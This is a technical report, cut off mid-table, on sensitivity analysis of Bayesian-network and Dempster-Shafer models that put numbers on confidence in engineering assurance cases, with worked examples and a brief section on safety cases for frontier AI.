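# Sensitivity analysis of Bayesian-network and Dempster-Shafer confidence models for assurance cases

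## Assurance cases and the reasons for putting numbers on them

An assurance case is a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system has a stated property. The property is most often acceptable safety, in which case engineers call the argument a safety case. Standards or regulators require such cases for cars, railway signalling, nuclear power, defence equipment, and oil and gas installations, according to *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024). *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) reports that safety engineers began in the 1970s to ask for an explicit argument for how a system's design, checks and tests combined to make it safe, and that in the 1990s they structured this argument as claims that rest on further claims and finally on evidence.

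An assurance case serves both the developers, who write it partly to find out whether the system really is safe, and the evaluators, who decide on deployment and want to understand the reasons for believing the system is safe without redoing the work. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, point out that a case cannot create those reasons, which must already lie in the system's design. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering*, requires a case to contain at least a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions, but places no requirements on their quality. A case can therefore contain every required part and still be weak, so its readers have to judge how strongly to believe the conclusion.

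### A small example

Suppose a manufacturer has to show that some control software contains no unreachable code, meaning code that never runs in normal operation, such as disabled debugging routines. Engineers treat such code as hazardous because a fault may make it run, with unpredictable results. The argument below adapts an example from *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025).

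1. Top claim: the software contains no unreachable code.
2. First subclaim: testing shows that there is none. The evidence is a report that tests written from the requirements exercised the code to a specified level of coverage.
3. Second subclaim: static analysis, which examines the code without running it, shows that there is none. The evidence is the output of the analysis tool.
4. Side-claim: these two methods are enough, and they are different enough to fail independently of each other.
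5. Defeater: the testers measured coverage on the source code, and the machine runs the compiled code, which may differ.

In a real case the top claim would be something like "the system is acceptably safe", and the claim about unreachable code would be many levels below it, but the case would have the same kinds of parts. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is a test result, analysis, review or similar item that supports a claim. A side-claim states a condition under which a step of the argument holds. Logically it is another premise, but Bloomfield and Rushby treat it separately because such conditions are often the main source of remaining doubt.

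A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an item of evidence or a step of the argument might fail. A vague doubt becomes a defeater when somebody ties it to a particular point in the argument and words it so that others can confirm or refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish undercutting defeaters, which show that the evidence is inadequate for its claim, from rebutting defeaters, which give evidence that the claim is false. The defeater in the example is undercutting because it gives no reason to think that the software contains unreachable code. The manufacturer can answer it by measuring coverage again on the compiled code. In other cases, the developers show that the objection was mistaken or openly accept it as a residual risk.

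Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, and its current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC). GSN draws a claim (a goal) as a rectangle, a reasoning step (a strategy) as a parallelogram, and a reference to evidence (a solution) as a circle. A dashed arrow marks a challenge, and a cross marks whatever the challenge has defeated. Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE) comes from the safety consultancy Adelard, whose page *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* describes only the three elements in the name. The most important difference for what follows is how the notations treat conditions. A GSN assumption is a deliberately unsubstantiated statement, whereas a side-claim in Bloomfield and Rushby's variant of CAE needs its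 own support and so can carry a degree of confidence like any other claim.

### Whether evidence is trustworthy and whether it is relevant

The coverage report in the example can be weak evidence in two ways. It may be untrustworthy because the coverage tool miscounted or somebody lost half the logs. Or its figures may all be correct but do little to support the claim above it. The defeater about source code is a doubt of the second kind, about relevance.

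SCSC makes the same distinction but calls relevance "appropriateness". It treats trustworthiness as a property of the document and appropriateness as a property of the link between the document and the claim. Its example is a hypothetical insulin pump whose safety argument refers to the pump's design documentation. A fault in the word processor, or the use of the wrong version of the document, would make the documentation untrustworthy. If a patient has altered the pump, the documentation may be sound but describe a different device. SCSC then does a sensitivity analysis in words, asking how much each doubt would affect the rest of the argument. It reasons that a fault in the document matters little because tests of the pump as built should reveal it.

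Bloomfield and Rushby separate the trustworthiness of evidence from its relevance by putting two claims above each item of evidence in the argument. The lower claim is about what was measured ("the tests achieved the specified coverage"), and the upper claim is the useful conclusion drawn from it ("there is no unreachable code"). Trustworthiness matters for the lower claim, and relevance matters for the step from the lower claim to the upper one.

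Relevance also has a mathematical form. In their 2020 paper Bloomfield and Rushby consider a test oracle, the means by which testers judge whether a test has passed. The evidence for its soundness is that it performed well in extensive validation against the previous version of the system, which seems strong until one learns that the requirements have since changed. The question to ask is whether the evidence can tell a sound oracle from an unsound one, and one measure of this, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

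(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and P(e | not c) the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If an oracle that is sound for the new requirements would have passed the old validation with probability 0.9, and an unsound one with probability 0.1, the measure is 0.8. If both would have passed with probability 0.9, it is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby put the oracle's old validation record at zero, unless further evidence shows how the oracle copes with the changed requirements. They mostly recommend such measures as a discipline for thinking, with "low", "medium" and "high" in place of numbers.

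This check is still needed when the claim has a high probability given the evidence, because the assessors may already have believed the claim strongly, in which case the evidence contributed almost nothing. An analyst who enters 0.9 for the coverage report in a numerical model also ought to know whether the remaining 0.1 represents doubt about the tool or doubt about the result's relevance, because rerunning the tool can address only the first.

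### A probability in the claim and confidence in the claim

In these models, confidence is a person's degree of belief that a claim is true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Doubt is one minus that number. Some claims already contain a probability. For example, the claim for a nuclear protection system may be that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a probability internal, because it is part of what the argument is meant to prove. It describes chance in the world, such as how often components fail. They call confidence in the claim external, and it describes how sure the assessors are that the internal figure is right.

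The failure probability stated in a claim is separate from the assessor's confidence in the claim, though the two are easily confused. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. If the claim is true, the chance of failure on the next demand is below 0.0001. If it is false, the claim sets no limit, and at worst the system is certain to fail. The assessor's overall probability of failure on the next demand could then be as high as 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 1, which is about 5%, or some 500 times the figure in the claim. Few assessors would expect that worst case, but a very small failure probability gives little assurance by itself while the assessor still sees a one-in-twenty chance that the claim is false.

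With the same evidence, an assessor must be at least as confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands as that it fails less than once in 10,000, because the second claim implies the first. A confidence figure is therefore meaningless unless the reader knows the exact claim it refers to. The methods in the rest of this report calculate external confidence, although the claims may well contain probabilities.

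### What the numbers are for

Assurance never reaches certainty, and more of it costs more, so somebody has to decide when the work is sufficient. That decision sets a threshold, even if nobody writes it down. Industrial standards already grade the effort by risk. DO-178C, which covers software in commercial aircraft, has five levels, from A to E. Bloomfield and Rushby think the main use of numerical confidence is to give a team a reasoned way to accept less evidence for the lower-risk parts of a system.

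Numbers also allow comparison between two arguments for the same claim, or between versions of one argument with and without an additional test. They can show that a team has worked hard on one branch of a case and neglected a neighbouring one. They are also less ambiguous than words. Bloomfield and Rushby recall the planning of the Bay of Pigs invasion, where people understood "fair chance" differently and the misunderstanding contributed to the failure.

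The remaining use is to find the part of the argument that matters most, as the unreachable-code example shows. Bloomfield and Rushby suppose 95% confidence in the testing subclaim and 90% in the static-analysis subclaim. If the two methods fail independently, both are wrong with probability 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%, which leaves 99.5% confidence. They then multiply by their confidence in the side-claim that the methods are independent and sufficient, say 90%, and arrive at about 89.5% for the top claim. Improving the tests enough to raise the testing subclaim from 95% to 99% brings the top claim only to 89.9%, while raising the side-claim from 90% to 95% brings it to 94.5%. On these figures, a team with one month left should spend it checking the side-claim rather than improving the tests.

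The same example gives a reason for caution, because the ranking depends partly on the formula rather than the software. The combined figure of 89.5% is lower than the 95% from testing alone because the multiplication follows a pessimistic convention of giving neither method any credit if the side-claim is false. An analyst who allowed some credit in that case would get a higher total and a less dominant side-claim.

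Few practitioners put numbers on their confidence in an assurance case. Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, all of whom had used some form of review to gain confidence in a case, and 12 of whom had used defeaters. Only two had applied a quantitative method to a real system, and 13 held a negative opinion of such methods. More of them had used the results of confidence assessment, which were mostly qualitative, to communicate with interested parties (14) than to decide on deployment (6). The sample was small and came from the investigators' own professional contacts, but it spanned several industries, and nothing in it suggests that many real decisions are based on numerical confidence estimates.

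The main worry is false precision. A calculated confidence of 0.86 looks like a measurement, although most of its inputs are someone's estimates. People who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too, and stop asking for the reasons behind it.

Bloomfield and Rushby first check that the argument is logically sound, then search for defeaters, and only then calculate confidence, as a supplement to the first two judgements. Many other methods check the logic only informally, so they rely more on the calculation.

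Most of the proposed calculations use either Bayesian networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain statements, each with a table of probabilities given the statements it depends on. Confidence in the top claim is calculated from the evidence using these tables and the laws of probability. Dempster-Shafer theory divides the weight of evidence among belief in a claim, disbelief in it and uncommitted uncertainty, so ignorance can be represented separately rather than as a probability of one half. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs of either kind of model to measure how much confidence in the top claim changes.

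### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that some deployments of these models meet the ordinary definition of a safety-critical system, one whose failure could cause deaths or significant property damage. A growing literature proposes safety cases for them, but applying the conventional approach is not straightforward. A conventional case draws on reasons for safety that engineers designed into the system, and Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems built by machine learning may lack the structure needed to supply such reasons.

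The arguments therefore differ from those for a pump or a signalling system. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the usual classification. An inability argument is that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the measures that constrain it. A trustworthiness argument is that it behaves as desired even though it could cause substantial harm. Trustworthiness here is a property of the AI system, not of a test report. A deference argument relies on credible AI advisers who vouch for the system.

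*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, which had relatively well-established methods, and that these would stop working as capabilities crossed dangerous thresholds. Developers would then need control and trustworthiness arguments, which had less settled methods, and the stakes would be higher. Outsiders have had little chance to examine how developers argue these points. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found that, as of August 2026, frontier developers still did not give customers safety cases for the models they sell, although a customer could use one to build a control argument for its own product.

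## How a Bayesian network calculates confidence in an argument

The calculation for the unreachable-code example treated its two methods and the side-claim as independent. A Bayesian network does the same kind of calculation for any number of statements, including statements that depend on one another. *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) requires each node in the graph to have a finite number of states and the arrows to form no loops. An arrow runs from a parent node to a child node. A node's conditional probability table gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states. If a node has no parents, its table has a single row, which gives the prior probability of each state.

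Together the tables fix the probability of every possible combination of states, by the product

P(X1, …, Xn) = P(X1 | parents of X1) × … × P(Xn | parents of Xn).

An analyst who draws no connection at all between two nodes is also making an assumption, which is that learning about one gives no information about the other.

### From the argument to a number

The analyst first chooses the nodes. For the unreachable-code argument, four yes/no nodes are enough: the top claim, the testing subclaim, the static-analysis subclaim and the side-claim that the methods are sufficient and independent. The analyst then draws an arrow from each of the other three nodes to the top claim and fills in the tables. The three parent nodes get the priors used earlier, 95%, 90% and 90%, and the top claim gets an eight-row table. The last two columns below show alternative ways to fill in that table.

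| Testing subclaim | Static-analysis subclaim | Side-claim | P(top claim), no credit without the side-claim | P(top claim), some credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 1 | 1 |
| true | false | true | 1 | 1 |
| false | true | true | 1 | 1 |
| false | false | true | 0 | 0 |
| true | true | false | 0 | 0.9 |
| true | false | false | 0 | 0.9 |
| false | true | false | 0 | 0.9 |
| false | false | false | 0 | 0 |

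Confidence in the top claim is the sum of the entries, each multiplied by the probability of its row. The no-credit column gives about 89.5%, as before, and the other column gives 98.5%. This choice of convention is at least visible in the network, as three entries in a table.

The last step is to enter evidence, which means fixing a node at its observed state. ("Evidence" has a different meaning in an assurance case.) If a review confirms the side-claim, the analyst sets that node to "true" and both columns give 99.5%. If the review refutes it, one column gives zero and the other 89.6%. Through Bayes' theorem, evidence also affects nodes against the direction of the arrows. If someone finds unreachable code, the top claim is false, and confidence in the nodes above that claim in the graph also falls. Software does this arithmetic for larger networks.

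### Tables that grow too fast

A table for a claim with n yes/no parents needs 2^n rows, because each added parent doubles the number of rows. Three parents need 8 rows and ten need 1,024. A claim that all twenty hazards have been dealt with, with one parent for each hazard, would need more than a million. Nobody can estimate that many probabilities, so analysts use a formula that generates the rows from a few numbers.

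Noisy-OR suits supports that can each suffice. Parent i, when true, establishes the claim with probability pi, independently of the other parents. A further number, the leak λ, is the probability that the claim is true for some reason outside the model when none of the parents holds. The claim is then false only if the leak and every true parent all fail to establish it:

P(claim true) = 1 − (1 − λ) × product of (1 − pi) over the parents that are true.

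Noisy-AND suits supports that are all needed. Definitions of it vary, and the version here is the mirror image of noisy-OR. Parent i, when false, defeats the claim with probability pi, and the leak λ is the probability that the claim fails although every parent holds:

P(claim true) = (1 − λ) × product of (1 − pi) over the parents that are false.

Each formula requires n + 1 numbers for n parents, so a node with ten parents needs 11 estimates instead of 1,024. With two parents, p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.8 and a leak of 0.1, the formulas give the following tables.

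| Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Noisy-OR | Noisy-AND |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.982 | 0.900 |
| true | false | 0.910 | 0.180 |
| false | true | 0.820 | 0.090 |
| false | false | 0.100 | 0.018 |

If the parents are also independent of one another, an analyst with confidence ci in each parent i can calculate confidence in the claim without the table. It is 1 − (1 − λ) × product of (1 − pi × ci) for noisy-OR, and (1 − λ) × product of (1 − pi × (1 − ci)) for noisy-AND, where both products run over all the parents.

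Gattani (2023), in *Experimental Design using Bayesian Network Simulation-based Assurance Cases*, explains that such gates cut the count from exponential to linear by assuming "independence of causal interaction", which means that each parent helps or fails to help regardless of the others. The eight-row table above does not fit this pattern. Testing and static analysis can each suffice, but a false side-claim weakens both, so neither formula fits all three parents at once. Adding a node solves the problem, with a noisy-OR joining the two methods and a noisy-AND joining the result to the side-claim. The two columns of that table then differ only in the probability that a false side-claim defeats the argument, which is 1 in one column and 0.1 in the other. Where a full table already exists, Gattani points to an algorithm by Zagorecki and Druzdzel that finds the closest noisy gate, generalised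 to nodes with more than two states.

### Networks that copy the argument

The most direct way to turn an assurance case into a network is to keep the structure of the argument. Each claim becomes a node, and confidence passes along arrows from the evidence up to the top claim. Hobbs and Lloyd (2012) did this in *The Application of Bayesian Belief Networks to Assurance Case Preparation*. According to Gattani, they made each leaf an elementary item of evidence and let the structure of the network represent the argument. They also suggested asking reviewers, before anyone runs the tests, whether they would accept the conclusion as demonstrated if all the evidence were demonstrated. A reviewer who answers no has found a weakness while there is still time to plan better evidence.

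BlackBerry QNX's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* describes how the company expressed the same argument in two forms. It used Goal Structuring Notation for external auditors, who expect that format, and a Bayesian network to convince its own safety engineers that the argument was valid.

Denney, Pai and Habli built a network in *Towards Measurement of Confidence in Safety Cases* for part of the safety case of an experimental drone at NASA's Ames Research Center. The claim was that the autopilot correctly calculates the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. This depended on the air-speed probe giving correct values, the specification using the right formula and calibration constant, and the code implementing the specification. The leaves of the network are the sources of uncertainty that Denney and colleagues found in this argument, such as the wind-tunnel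 calibration, the expert review of the formula and the machine-generated proof about the code. Intermediate nodes group these leaves, and the top node represents acceptance of the claim.

Denney and colleagues give each node five states, from "very low" to "very high", each covering a fifth of the scale from 0 to 1. Even two parents then produce 25 combinations, so they also fill the tables by formula. They give each leaf a normal distribution cut off at 0 and 1, centred on the analyst's confidence, with a variance that reflects how firmly the analyst holds it. For a node with parents, the centre is a weighted average of the parents' values and the variance is one divided by the sum of the weights. For example, confidence that the computation is correct is centred at (100 × proof + 100 × specification) / 200, with a variance of 0.005.

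An average is a questionable choice here. If confidence is 0.9 in the proof and 0.1 in the specification, the formula centres confidence in the computation on 0.5, "medium", although a flawless proof that the code implements a wrong formula is no reason to trust the result. A noisy-AND would have given a low value. The cut-off distributions can also be misleading. Denney and colleagues represent 90% confidence in the calibration by a curve with a centre of 0.9 and a variance of 0.05, but cutting off the part above 1 leaves a mean of about 0.78 and only about half the probability in "very high".

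Nešić and colleagues object to an earlier group of network methods on related grounds. A full table has rows for cases in which some of the premises are false, and nobody can estimate those rows reliably. If the analyst fills them generously, confidence in the conclusion stays high even after a crucial premise turns out to be false. Their answer is to put 1 in the row where everything holds and 0 in every other row. The calculation then gives a lower limit on confidence:

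P(conclusion) ≥ P(conclusion | rule and premises all hold) × P(rule) × P(premise 1) × … × P(premise n).

The "rule" is the inference from the premises to the conclusion, and it has its own node. Its probability is 1 if someone has proved that the rule follows from the stated definitions, or if a standard prescribes it and the case argues only for compliance with that standard. Where evidence supports a claim directly, Goal Structuring Notation leaves the rule unstated, so Nešić and colleagues add a node for it, such as "passing these tests implies that the hazard is gone". Doubt about the evidence's relevance is doubt about this added rule. They fix the evidence itself at "true" and put doubt about its trustworthiness, which depends on how it was produced, into separate claims, such as that the tool was qualified or the reviewers were competent.

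In their worked example a system is acceptably safe if its developers have identified all the hazards and dealt with both of the ones they found. The evidence comes from review, testing and formal verification, to which they assign rule probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Four supporting claims about tools and staff get 0.99 each. The remaining entries are 1, so the lower limit is

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99^4 = 0.81.

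Nešić and colleagues chose the three rule probabilities so that the total would resemble a published figure of about 0.8, so the 0.81 is not a finding about any system. When they added 18 more hazards, each well dealt with, the limit fell to 0.56. They regard this fall as realistic, since every hazard leaves some doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend plain multiplication but no longer do so for general use, because the result at the top of a large argument is always very low and hardly depends on what the argument is.

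Both positions are right about some arguments. If every premise is needed, as with a list of hazards, and the premises are independent, multiplying is correct and a low result should worry the developers. If the premises are alternatives, the zeros are wrong. For the testing and static-analysis subclaims, the zeros would give a lower limit of 85.5%, compared with the 99.5% calculated earlier for two independent methods. Nešić and colleagues reply that if a conclusion can hold without one of its premises, that premise is irrelevant, and including it is a recognised fallacy. But engineers often add a second method in case the first one fails, and that does not seem to be a mistake in reasoning.

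### Networks that model how the evidence came about

An analyst can estimate how likely a test result would be if the system were sound and how likely it would be if the system were faulty, instead of estimating how strongly the result supports a claim. The network's arrows then run from the system to the test result, and the analyst uses Bayes' theorem to calculate from the observed result how likely the system is to be sound.

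In Gattani's example, testers run an algorithm three times and accept it if it succeeds at least twice. Each run succeeds with probability 0.80 if the algorithm works and 0.01 if it does not. Those two numbers and the binomial formula give every entry in the probability table for the number of successes. A working algorithm passes with probability 0.896 and a broken one with probability about 0.0003. If the testers required three successes out of three, a broken algorithm would pass about one time in a million, but a working one would pass only 51% of the time. Testers can make this comparison before they run anything and can check the success rates against records of past tests.

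Test results also depend on the oracle that judges them. Bloomfield and Rushby model a testing campaign with five nodes, in a network adapted partly from Littlewood and Wright's study of an argument with two legs. The developers derive the system and the test oracle from one specification, and the test result depends on both the system and the oracle. The fifth node is the specification's testability, meaning how likely tests derived from the specification are to show whether it meets the informal requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby added this node because an oracle is hard to assess directly, but reviewers can assess the specification it comes from. DO-178C has a similar objective, that developers should ensure each low-level requirement can be verified.

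| Node | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Specification correct | none | 99% |
| Testability high | specification correct / incorrect | 95% / 20% |
| System correct | specification correct / incorrect | 99% / 50% |
| Oracle correct | specification correct, testability high / low | 99% / 70% |
| Oracle correct | specification incorrect, testability high / low | 2% / 1% |
| Test passed | system correct, oracle correct / bad | 100% / 50% |
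| Test passed | system incorrect, oracle correct / bad | 5% / 30% |

These 13 numbers determine the probabilities of all 32 combinations of states. If no arrows were missing, the analyst would need 31 numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby omit the arrow from testability to the system because the testability node represents only whether the specification can be tested, not its quality in general.

Before anyone has assessed testability, the oracle is correct with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.70 = 97.55% if the specification is correct, and 0.20 × 0.02 + 0.80 × 0.01 = 1.2% if it is not. The probability that the system and the oracle are both correct is therefore 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.9755 + 0.01 × 0.50 × 0.012 = 95.61%. The same sum for the other three combinations completes the middle column of the table below, and multiplying each probability by its pass rate gives the last column.

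| System and oracle | Probability before the test | Probability together with a pass |
|---|---|---|
| both correct | 95.61% | 95.61% |
| system correct, oracle bad | 2.90% | 1.45% |
| system incorrect, oracle correct | 0.97% | 0.05% |
| both bad | 0.52% | 0.16% |

The last column adds up to 97.27%, the probability that the system passes the test. The first two rows, where the system is correct, make up 99.79% of that total, so passing the test raises confidence in the system from 98.51% to about 99.8%. About three quarters of the remaining doubt comes from the bottom row, where the system is faulty and the oracle is bad, which was the least likely of the four cases before the test.

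This result differs slightly from the published one. Using the software tool Hugin, Bloomfield and Rushby report that an incorrect system passes with probability 33.07%. A recalculation for this reference from their printed tables gives 13.70%. Replacing the printed 30% for an incorrect system and a bad oracle with 30/35, or 85.7%, reproduces the 33.07% and every other result they report. Somebody may have typed 30 and 5 into a column that should add up to 100, and the tool then rescaled them, but this is a guess. The printed 30% is also the more natural value. With 85.7%, a bad oracle would pass incorrect systems more often than correct ones, which it passes half the time. That could happen if the oracle shared the system's mistakes, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not argue for this.

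| Quantity | Reported | From the printed tables | Reported, testability high | From the printed tables, testability high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test passed, if the system is correct | 98.53% | 98.53% | 99.45% | 99.45% |
| Test passed, if the system is incorrect | 33.07% | 13.70% | 13.33% | 7.58% |
| System correct, if the test is passed | 99.49% | 99.79% | 99.85% | 99.91% |
| System correct, if the test is failed | 59.21% | 52.96% | 36.33% | 34.86% |

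All later calculations with this network use the printed tables. Repeating them requires the testability node, even when nobody has observed it. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a simpler table without testability, in which the oracle is correct with probability 95% or 2%. With that table, a correct system passes 97.26% of the time, not the 98.53% they report.

The correction weakens one of their conclusions. They judged that testing was rather weak evidence in this model, because an incorrect system was too likely to pass and a rejected system too likely to be correct. The recalculated figures raise a passed test's score on Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure from 0.50 to 0.76, which is fairly good evidence. They are still right about rejected systems. After a failed test, the system is slightly more likely than not to be correct, because correct systems are so much more common in this model that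 a bad oracle's false alarms outnumber the true alarms.

A failed test also changes confidence in everything that could have caused the failure. Confidence in the oracle falls from 96.6% to 33.8%, and confidence in the specification from 99% to 78.1%. An engineer would reason the same way and check the oracle before rewriting the software. A network that copies the argument, with separate branches for the oracle and the test result, has no arrow through which a failed test could lower confidence in the oracle. It would also miss the link through the specification. If the system is incorrect, the specification is more likely to be wrong, which lowers the probability that the oracle is correct to 65%. An analyst who treated the system and the oracle as independent would calculate that an incorrect system passes 5.9% of the time, less than half the true figure for this model.

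Bloomfield and Rushby then suppose that the developers test only after reviewers have judged testability to be high. Doubt about a system that passes falls from 0.21% to 0.09%, mostly because the oracle is now more likely to be right. They do not mention that, on their numbers, about one specification in 17 would fail the review, and most of those rejected would be correct.

They also worked through the same campaign as an ordinary argument, averaging the confidence in its subclaims: 97% that the software passed its tests, 99% for the specification and 92% for the oracle. This gave 96% confidence in the top claim. Supporting the oracle with a testability assessment and reviews raised confidence in both the oracle and the top claim to 98%. Both methods identified the oracle as the weak spot, but averaging cannot show how the oracle's errors correlate with the system's, and it gives no figure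 for a failed test.

Somebody has to design the better model. A program could apply Nešić and colleagues' rules to any argument that meets their requirements, and Denney and colleagues thought that their networks might also be generated automatically from the argument and its list of uncertainties. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no automatic method can produce a network like the one for testing, because the argument does not contain the relationships that the network needs. For example, the argument for correctness does not record that the oracle and the system come from the same document, so an analyst has to think to ask about this and find it out.

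The network also needs a prior for the system, which the analyst may find hard to justify. With a 50% prior that the system is correct and the same two pass rates, an assessor would be only about 88% confident after a passed test. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their own numbers were "plucked from the air". They value the exercise more for the relationships it reveals than for the values. They recommend simple propagation through the argument as the default, with a Bayesian network only for steps whose subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways. They suggest that drawing the network should be enough to identify those steps.

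## How Dempster-Shafer theory combines evidence

In a Bayesian network, an analyst who is ignorant about a claim and one who has strong evidence on both sides can enter the same prior of 50%. Dempster-Shafer theory, which Dempster proposed in 1967 and Shafer extended in 1976, distinguishes these situations by letting the analyst leave some weight uncommitted.

### Mass, belief and plausibility

For each claim, the analyst divides a total weight of 1 among "true", "false", and "unknown", which is the set containing both possibilities. The weight on each set is its mass. Mass on "unknown" is weight that the evidence gives no reason to assign to either "true" or "false".

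Belief in the claim is the total mass that supports it, and plausibility is the total mass that does not contradict it:

belief = m(true)

plausibility = m(true) + m(unknown) = 1 − m(false).

Disbelief is m(false). In an example from *Assessing the Overall Sufficiency of Safety Arguments* (Ayoub, Chang and colleagues, 2013), a reviewer gives 0.5 to a node of the argument being sufficient for its purpose and 0.2 to it being insufficient. The remaining 0.3 is unknown, so belief is 0.5 and plausibility is 0.8.

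| Evidence about the claim | m(true) | m(false) | m(unknown) | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A little, evenly balanced | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A great deal, evenly balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An analyst who could enter only a single probability would probably enter 50% in all three cases. A Bayesian network can also record how firm an estimate is, but only with extra structure. Denney and colleagues, for example, used the variance of each leaf for this.

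### Dempster's rule

Suppose two independent sources bear on the same claim. Source 1 assigns a mass of 0.80 to "true", 0.05 to "false" and 0.15 to "unknown". Source 2 assigns 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, respectively. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to whatever the two sets have in common. "Unknown" includes both "true" and "false", so the product of "true" and "unknown" goes to "true". "True" and "false" have nothing in common, so their product counts as conflict.

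| | Source 2: true, 0.60 | Source 2: false, 0.20 | Source 2: unknown, 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1: true, 0.80 | 0.48, true | 0.16, conflict | 0.16, true |
| Source 1: false, 0.05 | 0.03, conflict | 0.01, false | 0.01, false |
| Source 1: unknown, 0.15 | 0.09, true | 0.03, false | 0.03, unknown |

The total conflict is

K = m1(true) × m2(false) + m1(false) × m2(true) = 0.16 + 0.03 = 0.19.

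The rule discards this conflict and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, which is 0.81, so that they again add up to 1:

m(true) = (0.48 + 0.16 + 0.09) / 0.81 = 0.73 / 0.81 ≈ 0.901

m(false) = (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.03) / 0.81 = 0.05 / 0.81 ≈ 0.062

m(unknown) = 0.03 / 0.81 ≈ 0.037.

Belief in the claim is now 0.901 and plausibility 0.938. Further sources can follow in any order without affecting the result.

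The combined belief is higher than either source gave, which seems right for two independent sources that mostly agree. But the increase depends on how the rule treats conflict. An analyst who moved the 0.19 to "unknown" instead of discarding it would get a belief of 0.73, less than source 1 gives alone. Zadeh's objection to the rescaling concerns sources that contradict each other almost completely. If they contradict each other completely, K is 1 and the rule is undefined.

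New evidence also affects ignorance differently from balanced evidence. If the analyst starts with no evidence and adds source 1, the result is the same as source 1 alone, with a belief of 0.80 and 0.15 unknown. If the analyst starts with 0.5 on true and 0.5 on false, the same source gives 0.826 true, 0.174 false and nothing unknown. When the analyst assigns all the prior weight to true or false, as in this second case, Dempster-Shafer theory agrees with Bayes' theorem, which gives the same result for a 50% prior and evidence that is 4.75 times as likely if the claim is true. This figure is the ratio of source 1's plausibilities for "true" and "false" (0.95 and 0.20).

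Multiplying the masses is justified only if the sources are independent. If an analyst entered the same test report twice under different names, belief would rise without any new evidence.

### Turning an expert's opinion into masses

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews twelve such techniques, six of which use Dempster-Shafer theory or a close relative. Each of these six has to obtain masses from reviewers, who do not normally think in those terms, and then propagate the masses up through the argument.

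Cyra and Górski developed one of the earliest of these schemes for what they called trust cases. As Graydon and Holloway describe it, the expert gives two ratings to each fact, each assumption and each warrant, which is the statement that the premises support the conclusion. One rating is a decision, from rejectable (0) through opposable (1/3) and tolerable (2/3) to acceptable (1). The other is confidence in that decision, in six steps from "lack of confidence" (0) to "for sure" (1). Apart from a scaling function that adjusts the ratings first, the conversion is

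belief = confidence × decision

disbelief = confidence × (1 − decision)

unknown = 1 − confidence.

"Tolerable, with very high confidence" means a decision of 2/3 and a confidence of 4/5. Without the scaling, that gives a belief of 0.53, a disbelief of 0.27 and 0.20 unknown. The inverse formulas convert the result for the top claim into a decision and a confidence level, so reviewers never need to see the masses.

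Cyra and Górski derived the scaling functions from an experiment with 31 Master's students, who assessed the conclusions of simple arguments from given assessments of the premises. When a student assessed the same conclusion twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 of a category, depending on the type of argument and the rating. The calculated answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 of a category, so the formulas matched the students' answers about as closely as the students' repeated answers matched each other. Graydon and Holloway object that Cyra and Górski tested the scaling functions on the same data they used to set them, and that experienced assessors may reason differently from students.

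Ayoub and colleagues ask reviewers for masses directly. For each item of evidence, the reviewer states one degree of belief that it is sufficient to support its claim and another that it is insufficient. They ask for both mainly to counter confirmation bias. As an example of this bias, they cite the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The people who wrote and reviewed that safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because of its past record, and missed the design flaws that destroyed it. A reviewer who has to say how far the evidence is insufficient must at least look for its faults. Ayoub and colleagues report that this helped in their preliminary use of the method, but they did not test it in an experiment.

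A group at LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, returned to pairs of ratings. In *Confidence Assessment Framework for Safety Arguments* (2017), experts give a decision on each lowest-level claim and their confidence in that decision. For *Modelling Confidence in Railway Safety Case* (2018), the group surveyed safety experts to estimate how much confidence the techniques prescribed in railway standards justify. A survey makes the inputs less dependent on one person, but it still measures experts' opinions rather than how often the techniques succeed.

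### Rules for the steps of an argument

Dempster's rule suits two sources that each address the whole claim. In most steps of an assurance argument, however, the premises cover different parts of the claim, or the claim needs all of them. Cyra and Górski distinguish four types of argument by the effect of a false premise:

| Type | Effect if one premise is false |
|---|---|
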